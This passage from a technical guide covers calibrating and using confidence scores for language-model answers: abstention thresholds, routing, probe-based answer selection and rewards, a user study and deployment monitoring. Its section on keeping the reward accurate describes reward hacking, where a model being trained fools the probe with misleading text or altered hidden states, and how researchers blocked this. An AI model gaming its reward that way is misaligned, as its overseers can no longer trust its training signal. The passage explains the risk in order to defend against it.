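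A calibration curve fitted on one dataset can reduce or increase calibration error on another. Ma and colleagues fitted isotonic regression to Llama 3.1 8B's average answer-token probabilities on GSM8K and applied it to the much harder GSMHard, which cut ECE there by 0.209 compared with no calibration. The reverse transfer raised ECE on GSM8K by 0.189. Applying a curve fitted to Qwen3 4B to Llama's answers to the same GSM8K questions raised ECE by 0.458, so a calibration curve should be checked again before it is used with another model.

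### When to answer and when to abstain

The right threshold depends on the consequences of each outcome. Suppose a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses 4 and abstaining gains 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of

p · 1 − (1 − p) · 4 = 5p − 4

This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so the system should answer above 0.8 and abstain below it. In general, with a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L/(G + L). If abstaining is worth A, because a person then handles the question, the threshold rises to (L + A)/(G + L). With A = 0.5, the threshold in this example is 0.9.

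The rule only works with calibrated probabilities. After the fall in accuracy from 60 to 30 percent, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a true probability of 0.53, and answering at that score loses 1.33 on average. The system should then answer only when the uncorrected score is above 0.93, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.8.

#### Coverage and risk

Some organisations find it easier to limit the error rate than to estimate the harm from each mistake. In selective prediction, coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of them wrong, its coverage is 60 percent and its risk is 5 percent. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both coverage and risk.

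Xiao and colleagues tested this on answers from Llama 3 70B. At a risk of 5 percent, their judge, trained on eight models' answers, gave 30.0 percent more coverage than Llama's own P(True) and 10.8 percent more than an adapter trained on Llama's answers alone. The larger gain partly reflects a weak baseline, because Llama's P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.584 on MMLU. The two trained estimators had AUROCs of 0.849 and 0.803, so the 10.8 percent gain better shows how much coverage a moderate improvement in ranking adds.

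A system with an average risk of 5 percent may still show some answers that have only an 80 percent chance of being right. As Lucena notes, a case that barely passes a threshold is less likely to be right than the average case that passes. Where one mistake could do serious harm, requiring a minimum probability of being right for each answer is safer than limiting average risk.

Developers have to choose the threshold on one set of graded answers and measure the risk on another. The second set needs to be large. If 10 of 200 shown answers are wrong, the measured risk is 5 percent, but the true risk could be from about 3 to 9 percent.

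### Asking a stronger model, or choosing among answers

Instead of abstaining, a system can pass a doubtful answer on to a stronger model. Suppose a right answer is worth 20 cents and the stronger model costs 5 cents. If the small model's answer is right with probability p and the stronger model's would be right with probability s, paying for the second answer is worthwhile when

20 · (s − p) > 5, or p < s − 0.25

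If the stronger model correctly answers 90 percent of the questions sent to it (s = 0.9), the cut-off is 0.65. Those questions are harder than average, so the model's overall accuracy overstates s. If it gets only 70 percent of them right, the cut-off falls to 0.45.

Waiting for the small model's answer adds delay and expense, which the question-only routers described earlier avoid. However, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their probes predicted success less well when models reasoned longer, so checking the finished answer may suit reasoning models better.

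An estimator can also choose among several answers from the same model. Picking the answer with the highest score depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling doesn't change the choice, but it can change the result of weighted voting.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, 2026) tested using a probe's scores to choose among a model's attempts to fix its own errors. The system asked Gemma 3 12B to withdraw or correct each invented fact in its own long responses. It sampled many attempts, took a vote on whether to withdraw or correct, and kept the highest-scoring attempt of the winning kind. With 256 attempts per fact, choosing by probe score fixed or withdrew nearly 15 percentage points more errors than choosing by Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10.

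Success rates kept improving up to 256 samples, whereas Piotrowski and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring solution became worse than voting when there were many solutions. Voting before selecting may have helped, but the tasks differ too much to compare the results directly.

### Using a probe's score as a reward

Prasad and colleagues also used the probes to train Gemma through reinforcement learning. Checking a claim with Gemini 2.5 Pro and a web search is slow and expensive, so they had Gemini label a set of examples and trained probes to predict those labels. One probe identified factual claims, another predicted whether each claim was invented, and two more scored the withdrawals and corrections. The reward multiplied the score for a withdrawal or correction by the original Gemma's ratings for clarity and relevance.

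Over the first 300 training steps, computing these rewards cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system, which chose the best of 32 attempts and inserted corrections into the text, reduced invented facts by 58 percent. Of this, 35 points came from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the response, 13 from the corrections themselves, and 10 from the trained model inventing less in the first place. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original model reduced invented facts by roughly 31 percent, so much of the improvement did not depend on the reward. Without the insertions, the trained and original models both made about 63 claims per response, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the final responses, so any consistent mistakes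 it made could inflate the results, although the team also audited its labels by hand.

#### Keeping the reward accurate

A probe used as a training reward must be more robust than one used to select answers. Training moves the model towards responses that score highly, including those the probe overrates, so the probe's errors can become more common as training continues. The model can raise its score without giving better answers, either by writing text that misleads the probe or by changing its hidden states while writing much the same text.

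Prasad and colleagues blocked the second way by having the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. After 360 training steps, they compared this with having the probes read the trained model's own states. The probes chose among 32 attempts equally well with either, so the finished system did not need the frozen copy. The researchers warn that further training might change this.

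The monitoring probes were less reliable in use than their validation AUROC of 0.94 suggests. With a threshold of 0.7, they caught only 56 percent of the invented claims in the trained model's text, though 85 percent of the claims they flagged were invented. Anyone who trains a model on a probe's score should periodically grade fresh responses with the original grader. If the average reward rises but the graded accuracy does not, either the probe needs retraining or the model's training should stop.

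### How people use a confidence score

The estimate may also go straight to a user, who then decides whether to trust the answer. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues tested this with 181 people in the United States. Each answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Different groups saw different kinds of confidence scores beside the model's answers, including random ones.

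People relied more on the model's answers when a trained estimator gave them higher confidence. When the scores were random, people generally did not adjust their reliance to them. The weakest performers gained most from the confidence scores, but average accuracy changed little.

Some participants described their own rules, such as agreeing with the model whenever its confidence was above 45 percent. A cut-off like that ignores how serious a mistake would be, so a product may do better to turn the probability into advice, such as a recommendation to check the answer.

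Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary. Each group had only about 20 people, too few to measure modest effects on accuracy. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could judge the model's reliability without confidence scores. Users of a real product rarely get such feedback and might depend on the scores more. The questions were hard for non-experts, so the study doesn't show how people would use the scores on subjects they know well.

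### What to monitor after deployment

A threshold that worked at launch can later fail without any visible sign, because the scores still look plausible. Regularly grading a small random sample of answers can detect this.

- **Accuracy by confidence band.** Group the answers by score and compare each group's accuracy with its average score. Among 100 answers with scores near 0.85, fewer than 78 right answers would be a warning. The sample has to include answers that the system withheld, since an over-cautious estimator hides its mistakes there.
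- **Overall error rate.** Track it separately from the accuracy of the answers shown. Between rounds of grading, a change in the average score can give an early warning, and methods such as the one in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) estimate the new proportions of right and wrong answers without new labels.
- **New types of question.** Record the subject, language, format and length of incoming questions, and grade extra examples of any kind that was rare in the training data. A small group can do badly without affecting the overall figures.
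- **Changes to the model.** Rerun the graded test questions after any change to the model, its instructions, its token limit or its numerical precision. Radharapu and colleagues note that a probe may need retraining whenever the model it reads is fine-tuned. A change of grader also calls for a check, because a stricter grader can look like a less accurate model.

If only the bands are inaccurate, the scores need recalibrating. If AUROC has fallen too, the estimator needs new training data, and until then the system should send more answers to a person or a stronger model.
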